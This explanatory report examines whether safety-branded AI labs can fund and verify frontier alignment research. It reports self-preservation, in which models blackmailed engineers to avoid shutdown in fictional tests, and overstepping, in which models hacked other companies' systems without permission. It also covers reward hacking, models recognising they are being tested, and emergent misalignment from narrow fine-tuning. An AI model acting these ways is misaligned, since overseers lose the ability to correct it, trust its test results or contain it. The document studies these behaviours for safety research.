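# Can startups that sell themselves on AI alignment deliver safety research at frontier scale?

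## What a safety-branded lab is and what it would have to show

A safety-branded lab is an AI developer that presents safety or alignment as its main reason to exist and its main difference from rivals. An AI system is aligned when it pursues what its developers and users intend, and alignment research tries to bring this about and to detect when it has failed. The best-known safety-branded lab is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started in June 2024, takes the branding further. Its website announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", as Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks.

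SSI is also a neolab, the press's name for a research-led AI startup founded in the past two years or so, usually by people who left a large developer. Singh, citing The Economist, reports that in October 2026 there were 29 neolabs, that they had raised $23 billion in total, and that fewer than 35 percent of them had a commercial product. The categories of neolab and safety-branded lab overlap only in part. Thinking Machines Lab, for instance, is a neolab that promises AI that extends human will and judgement, but it does not sell itself mainly on safety.

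Talking about safety does little to distinguish these companies from the rest of the industry. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, were calling on developers to jointly limit the intelligence of future systems and to have safeguards in place before each increase. If the leaders of the largest commercial developer speak this way, a safety-branded lab has to distinguish itself by what it does. It would have to fund alignment research on the most capable models, let outsiders check that research, and continue it even when doing so costs it money.

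### How developers make a frontier model, and where alignment research comes in

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains frontier models. Training has two main stages.

In pretraining, developers feed a neural network (a program built from many simple connected units) billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A network trained on text typically learns to predict the next word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights or parameters, so that the network does slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed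 a great deal of information but has barely been prepared to work as an assistant.

Alignment research at this stage is largely about what goes into the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. Models trained on more text about misbehaving AI behaved worse when prompted to act as an AI assistant, and the difference persisted after later training. These models are small by frontier standards, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in frontier models.

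Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a process scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result.

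The alignment problem is easy to see in post-training, because the score only approximates what the developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds a shortcut that scores well but misses the purpose of the task. Much alignment research on post-training is about designing feedback that is harder to exploit this way.

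Other work begins once a model has been trained. Interpretability researchers try to explain its behaviour from its internal workings, evaluators put it in situations that might provoke bad behaviour, and others build systems to monitor it in use. Anthropic's list of its alignment research for 2026 covers every stage, including a method for confining hazardous knowledge to separate modules during pretraining and a benchmark of transcripts that monitoring systems miss.

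Anthropic found a concrete case of misalignment in 2025, when it placed models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas and some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4, then one of the company's newest models, did so in up to 96 percent of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the same evaluation, never resorting to blackmail.

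That is a real improvement on the test, but what it means elsewhere is less clear. Anthropic writes that when it began revising its training, it was unclear which fixes would carry over beyond the scenarios it had already caught. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested. A perfect score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has better dispositions or has learned how to behave in this kind of test.

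### Three things a buyer may mean by safety

A hospital or a bank that asks for "safe" AI probably wants reliable output from a system that does not invent legal precedents, write faulty code or give dangerous medical advice. It may also want safeguards that stop people from misusing the model to break into computers or get help with a biological weapon. Alignment of very capable systems concerns a different risk, which is that a system able to plan and act for long periods might conceal what it is doing or resist correction without anyone having asked it to.

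Different kinds of safety work benefit different people. A customer who buys a reliable model gets most of the benefit of its reliability. Protection against misuse mainly helps strangers, although it can also protect the developer from lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Aligning very capable systems would benefit everyone, but experts disagree about how much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some experts think human extinction through loss of control is plausible, while others consider such outcomes implausible. A buyer who considers them implausible has little reason to pay extra for protection against them.

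The word can therefore be used quite loosely. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* calls the AI safety field a coalition of camps whose priorities sometimes clash, and a company can satisfy one camp while doing nothing for another. Anthropic's work on confining hazardous knowledge appears on its alignment blog, though its most obvious use is to prevent misuse. A low rate of invented citations is good evidence that a model is reliable, but it does little to show that a much more capable successor would accept being switched off.

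### Why alignment is close to a credence good

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can inspect a coat before paying and judge a restaurant meal after eating it. A credence good is one the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, since a driver whose car runs well may never know whether it needed the new part.

Alignment comes close to this. Some failures surface, as the blackmail did, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had hacked into other companies' systems without permission. Testing can reveal failures, as Singh notes, but it cannot prove that no significant ones remain. A customer whose chatbot has behaved well for a year has learned little about how the next, more capable model would behave with wider powers.

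What this does to a market can be worked out. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, which has not been through peer review, model two firms that each choose between a reliable AI system and a cheaper, faster one. Reliability saves each user errors worth v, costs the firm an extra c per user, and imposes a delay that users value at ℓ. An honest certificate of quality exists, but only a fraction λ of users can understand it. The average buyer therefore sees an advantage of

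λv − ℓ

when the true advantage is v − ℓ. Once the firms have set their prices, the reliable one wins more than half the market only if λv − ℓ is greater than c. Suppose that v is 10, ℓ is 1 and c is 2 (numbers chosen here for illustration). Each user who moves to the reliable system then creates a net gain of 7, before any fixed costs, yet that system takes the larger share only if more than 30 percent of users understand the certificate. The firm can spend money to raise that fraction, at increasing cost. For some values of the fixed cost of building the better system, both firms sell the worse one even though society would gain from having one reliable supplier.

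Alignment looks even harder to sell than the reliability in the model. The user in the model at least receives v in the end, but most of the value of aligning a very capable system would go to people who are not customers. Even a buyer who fully understood the certificate would therefore have less reason to pay for it.

*AI Certification* (2021) separates credence attributes from what it calls "Potemkin" attributes. One important type of Potemkin attribute is the process behind a product, such as whether anyone tested it rigorously before release. An auditor who cannot certify that a model is aligned may still be able to establish which tests the developer ran and what the developer did when the model failed them.

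### What makes a promise believable

Buyers who cannot see quality look for costly signals, which are believable because a company without the claimed quality would find them too expensive. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, emphasises what a company would lose by breaking its word, and describes four ways to send such a signal. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink money into testing facilities at the outset, or take on a recurring cost, such as continuing verification by others. It can also make an investment that it may later recover, such as making its models more interpretable. Recoverable spending is the weakest evidence of motive, since a firm that cared only about profit might make the same investment.

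The useful test for any of these signals is how easily a lab could send it without doing what it stands for. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this fakeability. An essay about catastrophic risk is easy to fake, but giving a critic access to an unreleased model, with the right to publish any findings, is much harder to fake.

In practice, a safety decision often both costs a lab money and promotes its products. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. The company gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare. Anthropic gave up sales to the wider public, but it also told potential customers that it had built something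 exceptionally powerful. Because the decision concerned misuse, it bears only indirectly on alignment.

Adopting a particular legal form is an easier way to signal a commitment to safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The form gives directors legal cover for decisions that lower profit but does not oblige them to make any. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests. OpenAI's commercial arm adopted the same form in 2025, so a buyer can infer even less about either company from it.

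### Three tests

The case for founding such a lab depends on claims about influence and incentives that people in the field dispute. Whichever side is right, a company that asks for money or trust because of its alignment work should be able to meet three tests.

Affordability and access come first, because without them there is no research to assess. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers have internal models more capable than those available to the public. A company passes if it has income or renewable funding to cover alignment staff and computing power for years, and if its researchers can study current frontier models in the depth their questions require. That may mean reading a model's weights or changing its training, rather than just sending it prompts. A company fails if its money would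 run out with one investment round and it has no prospect of replacing it, or if its results come only from small models and it has no evidence that they carry over to larger ones. A rich company can also fail by spending nearly everything on capability, so figures for staff and computing power devoted to alignment are better evidence than a valuation.

The test of outside checking is whether anyone beyond the company can tell good alignment research from bad. To pass, a lab must either publish its methods and results in enough detail for others to repeat or challenge them, or give independent evaluators adequate access and let them publish unfavourable findings. A company's scores on its own test do not suffice, and neither does a clean report from a brief inspection, since testers with limited access or resources often miss faults. A company that publishes nothing fails, even if it has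 a good security reason for secrecy. Releasing a model's weights lets far more researchers study it but also makes its safeguards easier to remove, so a lab can improve its standing on checking while weakening its protection against misuse. Brundage acknowledges in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that full verifiability may sometimes be too high a bar. A partial pass is reasonable where outsiders can confirm some claims but not others.

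Who employs the checker also matters, because a checker whom the developer can replace has a reason to be lenient. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals under which developers would pay for oversight by private bodies that governments license. Public authorities have only begun to work on this. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor signed a law in June 2026 creating a pilot programme for independent verification organisations. The same paper concedes that certification achieves little unless it affects the decisions of buyers, regulators and investors.

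The conflict test is the hardest to pass. A company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious rival. NDTV Profit reports that some researchers at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI say commercial pressure is outweighing safety, and that a number have left in protest. People who resign are not a representative sample of staff, so their complaints are a reason to examine a company's decisions, not proof that it has failed. To pass, a company needs a documented occasion on which it gave up revenue or time to protect alignment work, and preferably more than one, under pressure from competitors. It fails if it weakens a commitment when that commitment starts to constrain it, or cuts the research when money gets tight. A company that has not yet faced such a conflict is untested. Research that also improves the product is weak evidence, because a company with no interest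 in safety would fund it anyway.

### The cases

Anthropic is the central case because it sells itself on safety and trains frontier models for a large market, so all three tests apply to it in full. OpenAI is the comparison because it has done alignment research at similar scale without making safety its main difference from rivals. SSI shows what happens when investors put in billions of dollars (Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* gives $7 billion) before there is a product to sell. Conjecture, a London startup that has pursued its own approach to building AI that people can understand and control, shows how far alignment research can get on a small budget.

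Three companies study models that other developers have built, so they avoid the cost of training their own but depend on others for access. This report includes Goodfire because it is trying to build a business on interpretability. Apollo Research tests models for deception, which is directly relevant to whether outsiders can check a developer's claims. Irregular tests models' hacking abilities and defences, which developers have a commercial reason to pay for. LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, has no shareholders, so it helps show which difficulties come from investors and which come from the cost of the research.

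## The arguments for and against founding one

The founders of a safety-branded lab build a technology they consider dangerous. Defenders expect the lab's research and example to reduce the danger more than its participation increases it, and critics expect the opposite. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have made the fullest case for founding one and are the critics' main target.

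### Research that needs frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the field needs an institution that works with large models and also puts safety first. On its account, some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, in which case researchers could not study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. Researchers need to see how such methods change as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, they will need large models to prove it. Anthropic also holds that access through an API, the interface customers use to send requests to a model, is too limited for interpretability research or experiments on training.

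Most of these premises support doing safety research on frontier models, but they do not show that it requires a new company. A researcher could join an existing developer or persuade one to give them deep access to its models. Founding a new lab makes sense only if existing developers would not allow enough of this work. Amodei made that judgement about OpenAI, where he had been vice president of research. In a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that he and his co-founders left because they felt OpenAI's leadership was not serious enough about building AI carefully.

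Some of Anthropic's own research plans did not need the largest models. The company intended to train traits such as deception into small models, where they could do little harm, and to measure how those traits changed with scale.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei compares studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and says that current models are far more informative. This supports the claim that important problems appear late. But it is also in some tension with the founding argument, because it suggests that working at the frontier in 2023 revealed less about those problems than Anthropic hoped at the time. Interpretability and other methods may still have needed those years to mature.

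The value of the research also depends on how hard alignment is, and Anthropic considers three scenarios. If alignment is easy, existing techniques nearly suffice and a careful lab adds little. If it is hard but achievable, the lab's research could help prevent a catastrophe, and Anthropic expects to matter most in this scenario. If it is essentially impossible, Anthropic says its role would be to collect the evidence and warn the world to stop building such systems. The company would then have to campaign against its own product, and its investors and staff would stand to lose if it succeeded.

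### Pulling rivals' standards up

Even a lab whose research is unremarkable might make the industry safer by example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "race to the top". AI companies compete for researchers, customers and public esteem, and some people prefer a company that behaves responsibly. If such a company does well, its rivals have a reason to copy it, which they can do more easily if it publishes its methods. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

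His best evidence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on which safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. He told CFR that the other companies followed with their own policies within a few months. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks do not prove that Anthropic caused them, because the companies were all under the same regulatory pressure.

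In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman soon announced that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Anthropic plausibly influenced that decision, since its promise was unusual and OpenAI responded quickly. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A rival can match an announcement more easily than the practice behind it, and job candidates and customers mostly see the announcement.

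thezvi also objects that Anthropic is running two races at once. By competing at the frontier it pushes others to build more capable systems as well as to adopt its safety practices, and if those practices are inadequate, the exchange is a poor one. Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. His argument is therefore a better reason to be a serious competitor than to be first.

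### Influence on policy and on researchers

Lawmakers listen to companies that build advanced AI, so a lab that wants strict rules may be able to win them. Amodei told Big Technology that he hoped Anthropic's growing size would help him influence the industry's direction. His November 2026 essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast developers could use new models to build better ones. Unlike a think tank that published the same proposals, a developer could start following them before the law required it to.

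So far this influence has worked better on rivals than on governments. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's September call to slow down, according to Alberto, but President Trump rejected it and the Chinese response was hostile. A company that stands to profit from new rules also invites suspicion. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", 150sec reports. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. Whether or not the charge is fair, a warning from a commercial lab is easier to dismiss than the same warning from someone with no financial stake.

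A safety mission helps with hiring too. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice. The field gains more from recruits who would otherwise have worked outside it, in finance for example, than from those who leave another lab's safety team, since their departure weakens that lab.

The advantage may not last. In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, the investor mhdempsey argues that researchers have been one of the last constraints on AI companies because they can threaten to leave, and that this threat weakens as AI takes over more of their work. His guess is that a shortage of safety talent may last only another 12 to 18 months. This matters for the race to the top, which depends heavily on competition for recruits.

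### What another team does to a race

The oldest objection to founding a lab is that one more competitor makes every competitor less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turn this into a model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

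c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting corners when μ is small but gains little by doing so when μ is large.

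Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to it, so the gain is εse/μ. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

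s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety because each team, being less likely to win, has less to lose from taking a risk.

Information changes the result. If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up: s = Δ/e, again up to 1. A leader with a rival close behind cannot afford many precautions. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

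| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

Adding a team raises the risk in every column. In the model, adding teams can lower the risk, but only when teams know just their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

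Most of this is discouraging for the founder of a safety-branded lab. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, whereas Anthropic's founders left an existing team to start another. Their results on information are also awkward, because a lab that publishes detailed tests of its models' abilities lets outsiders check its claims but also shows rivals how close they are. They acknowledge, however, that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to achieve.

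### Assumptions a careful entrant could break

In the model, every team feels the same enmity. An entrant that did not mind who succeeded would choose full safety and could still win if it were capable enough. To beat a rival that chose s = 2/3, it would need a capability lead of more than 1/3. This is a simple version of the claim that a careful lab can gain a lead and then use it for safety.

In the model, each unit of safety also lowers a team's score by exactly one unit. Published research could reduce that loss for every team. If a unit of safety lowered the score by only k units, the same calculation would give s = μ/(ken) when teams know no capabilities (this extension is worked out here, not in the paper). Going from two teams to three then leaves safety unchanged if k falls from 1 to 2/3, so the newcomer's research would have to reduce the loss by a third for all three teams. An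 eleventh team would have to reduce it by only about 9 percent. Later entrants therefore have less harm to make up for, at least in this version of the model.

The model also describes a single race in which the teams have no customers, employees or regulators. The race to the top relies on these people to reward careful companies while the race is still going on. An entrant that made safety visible and profitable would change what teams gain by cutting corners, which is set in advance in the model.

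Because the model does not include time, it shows how a new team can make the winner more reckless, but not how that team can make powerful AI arrive sooner. In reality, a well-funded entrant probably does both.

### How much safety would pay for lost time?

A small example shows what it would take to make up for lost time. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a new lab brings dangerous AI forward by T months and that each lost month of preparation adds a percentage points to the risk of disaster. The lab has a probability p of building the decisive system itself, and its system would be d points less risky than a rival's. For the lab to do no net harm, its influence must make its rivals' systems safer by at least

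x = (aT − pd)/(1 − p)

percentage points. Let a be 0.5, T be 6, p be 25 percent and d be 6. The lost time adds 3 points of risk, the lab's own care takes back 1.5, and rivals have to become 2 points safer to make up the rest. If the lab were no safer than its rivals, they would have to become 4 points safer. If it brought AI forward by 12 months instead of 6, the requirement would triple, from 2 points to 6, because its own care offsets only a fixed amount.

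Estimates of how much current proposals would slow AI down suggest that a lab that had sped up progress by six months could not easily reverse the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models a rule that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. He estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, though he stresses that these figures are medians of wide ranges. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept to it throughout. Postponing one large pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would add only two or three days of delay.

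A defender can reply that some months matter more than others. If early models really taught safety researchers almost nothing, then losing months in 2023 did little harm, while gaining a month now, with much better models to study, helps a lot. A lab could sensibly speed up early and slow down late. That defence only works if the lab does slow down later, and by then its shareholders, employees and competitors all give it reasons not to.

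### Investors, growth and the mission

A safety-branded lab could drift from its mission even if everyone involved is sincere. Training frontier models takes a great deal of money, and the lab has to raise most of it from people who expect a return. That return depends on growth, which depends on releasing better products quickly. Employees paid partly in shares come to have the same interest as investors. Each decision to release a little sooner or soften an inconvenient rule can look reasonable by itself, especially when the alternative is to fall behind a less careful rival, but after enough of these decisions the lab behaves like any other.

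In *Anthropic*, Matuschak criticized the company's 2023 strategy for not discussing the incentives of founders, funders and employees, who would all be under heavy pressure to accelerate. He thought a claim to resist such pressure needed much more justification. mhdempsey expects the stock market to add to the pressure, and argues that because investors will price in every sign of delay, protections that rely on executives' goodwill won't last long.

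Resignations offer some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, left on 9 February 2026, citing "pressures to set aside what matters most" in a resignation letter. The company announced $30 billion in new funding three days later. 150sec notes that the letter named no specific failures, so it shows that a senior researcher felt the pressure but not which decisions the pressure changed.

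Amodei answers by pointing to what Anthropic has given up. He told CFR that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He added that it had paid for interpretability research for about four years before the work showed any commercial promise. These were real sacrifices, but Anthropic made them when it was small. Its later changes to its own promises are better evidence of how it would act now that its revenue, and the revenue it would lose by a delay, are so much larger.

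### Grading one's own work

Any developer that tests its own models has a conflict of interest. It chooses the tests, decides what counts as passing, and loses money if the model fails. A lab that markets itself on safety has a further reason to be lenient, because a bad result would damage its reputation for safety.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* uses Boeing as a warning. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, the company hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies the same reasoning to AI. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. Karpf sees taking Amodei's warnings seriously as a reason to give him less power.

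Amodei now presents embedded evaluators as the way to verify what AI companies promise, and doesn't claim that companies can be left to regulate themselves. Anthropic was already planning in 2023 to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. This would be a large improvement on reading the company's own reports.

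But people who can see a problem may still be unable to stop it. thezvi doubts that audits and risk reports will do much unless a bad finding has consequences, and fears that an unwilling company could satisfy the wording of a reporting rule while ignoring its purpose. Amodei and Lifland both want governments to be able to block a dangerous model. If governments get that power, the company's own assessment will no longer be final, and its claim to be unusually careful will matter less.

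### Whether anyone pays for alignment

All of this assumes that safety can earn money. mhdempsey thinks the market has already shown otherwise. In his account, users disliked models that lectured them, the companies that moved fastest won customers, and safety teams came to look like a cost. Fortune makes the opposite case under the heading "Safety leads to sales", linking Anthropic's work on alignment and interpretability to the concerns of its business customers.

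The two views conflict less than they seem to. Customers will pay for the part of alignment research that makes today's products more reliable, but they have little reason to pay for the rest. mhdempsey's solution is to build safety into certification, service contracts and insurance. That could work well for failures that a contract can define and an insurer can price, but these don't include the failures alignment researchers fear most.

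### The forum debate on safety startups

Since 2024, people on the online forums where AI safety researchers discuss strategy have debated whether the field needs more for-profit companies. Many of those in favour start, fund or train such companies, so they have a stake in the answer.

Advocates' main argument is about speed and scale. Charities that work on AI safety rely on a few large donors, while venture capitalists put an estimated $190 billion into AI in 2025. Advocates point to an AI startup that raised $180 million in one round, about as much as some of the largest safety donors give in a year. A company can also offer its staff shares, which a charity cannot, and can look for another investor if one loses interest. Successful founders may later put their wealth into more safety work.

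Advocates also think that having to sell a product keeps research useful. They argue that a research group can spend years on a question nobody needs answered, as long as its donors stay convinced, whereas a company soon learns from a lack of customers that nobody needs its work. A product can also spread further than a paper, and once companies can buy a safeguard, governments can require them to have it. Critics object that businesses keep their discoveries secret. Advocates reply that many of those discoveries would not otherwise exist, and that companies sometimes let others use them for free, as Volvo did with its patent on the three-point seat belt.

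Critics reply that safety companies have a poor record of keeping to their mission, usually citing Anthropic. Some also argue that successful safety products could be harmful. Unreliable AI is hard to sell, so each improvement in reliability removes an obstacle to wider use and may encourage developers to go faster. Others worry that customers will pay for methods that work on today's models but fail on more capable ones, or that more companies will make it harder for the industry to agree on limits.

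Defenders answer that a handful of cases does not establish a pattern, and that a few startups can hardly speed up an industry that already spends vastly more on capability than on safety. They also cite a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 70 percent disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that has some chance of advancing capabilities. The company that ran the survey was promoting safety startups, and the result does not show how large a chance the respondents would accept.

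Advocates and critics often have different kinds of company in mind. Most of the products advocates describe, such as tools to monitor AI agents, block misuse of a model or test systems before a customer installs them, do not require training a frontier model. A company selling such tools adds little to the race and can start with modest funding. Anthropic, the critics' main example, builds frontier models, so its record is a weak argument against a company that sells monitoring software. The low cost of founding a monitoring company also does not justify founding another frontier lab.

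## What alignment research needs: computing power, people and access to models

Anthropic's founders argued that much of the important safety research needs frontier models, and that outsiders would not get enough access to do it. Later studies make it possible to check that claim case by case by looking at model access, meaning what a researcher is allowed to do with a model. With the least access, a researcher can only send prompts. With more, they can fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of their own) or read its weights and internal activity. Normally only the developer can change the training run that produces a new model.

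A startup with enough money can buy computing power for all of this work, but it can't always buy access to models, because a developer can refuse to share an unreleased model at any price.

### Training small and open models

In 2025, researchers outside the frontier labs discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley's team fine-tuned a model to answer programming requests with insecure code and not mention the flaws. When the team asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although the fine-tuning examples contained only code.

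This kind of experiment takes modest access to a model. OpenAI sells a fine-tuning service that trains a private copy of a model on a customer's examples without revealing the weights. Dubiński and colleagues used the service on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to test the usual remedies for emergent misalignment, including diluting the bad examples with harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions (under 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1). But when they asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the bad examples, the rates rose to 25 and 43 percent.

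The same pattern appeared with recipes. After training on a set in which a fifth of the recipes were poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o behaved normally towards a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer that used only the standard questions would have passed all of these models.

Other groups have moved to open-weight models, which anyone can download and train. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters, by training it on risky financial advice. Training it on about 40 examples of sound advice then seemed to reverse the effect, and the model stayed well behaved even when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers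 matched the lengths, the protection disappeared and the model became misaligned again.

The effect persists at 32 billion parameters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models of that size, along with Microsoft's Phi-4, and found that misalignment usually grew as a model learned the bad examples more thoroughly. They also trained models on human-written chemistry answers from Stack Exchange. Answers that readers had voted down caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some. Fine-tuning on almost anything may therefore weaken a model's earlier safety training, which makes it harder to tell how much of the effect comes from the examples being bad.

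So the phenomenon appears in models of very different sizes, but its frequency varies. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers 27 percent of the time after training on either bad medical or bad sports advice, and 35 percent after bad financial advice. These rates can't be compared directly with those for GPT-4o, because the researchers used different questions and training data. Size can also change the rate when the test stays the same. On *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful behaviour by models that act on a user's behalf, the full version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in 12.5 percent of cases, the mini version in 14.3 percent and the still smaller nano version in 18.5 percent. A researcher who studied only the smallest version would have overestimated the problem in the largest.

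A startup or university group without a frontier model could have discovered emergent misalignment. But it would have depended on OpenAI to let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, and it could not have checked whether the problem arises in OpenAI's unreleased models.

### Reading a closed model's internal activity

Researchers need access to a model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers, to study how it computes an answer. In 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, a method that Conjecture had helped to develop, to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into features a person can interpret, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

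In July 2026 the company published a newer method, the Jacobian lens, that needs no second network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents the method, which is meant to find concepts a model is using but has not put into words. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, it converts the list into a score for each token that could come next. The Jacobian lens makes the list readable at earlier layers too.

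They first calculated how a tiny change to the list at one layer would affect the final lists at the same position and all later ones. They repeated this over 1,000 prompts and took the average:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Here h is the list of numbers and J is a table that translates a list from the chosen layer into the form it would take at the end. To read the model at that layer, the researchers multiply its current list by J and apply the model's usual last step, which gives a ranking of the words the model is disposed to say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one text.

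When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens also showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised it was being tested. Suppressing those representations could bring out harmful tendencies that had stayed hidden. This is one more reason to be cautious about Anthropic's perfect scores in the blackmail test.

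The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues regard it as an approximation of the structure they are looking for.

A startup could have invented this method on an open model, because a thousand prompts are a tiny amount of data compared with what pretraining uses. Outsiders can already apply it to open models. The website Neuronpedia hosts readings for them, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one. But applying the lens requires a model's weights, and Anthropic does not release Claude's, so a startup could not have learned that this particular Claude model noticed it was being tested. The readings show that the method works on open models, but not whether suppressing similar words would change how those models behave in safety tests. Finding that out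 would require a separate experiment on each model.

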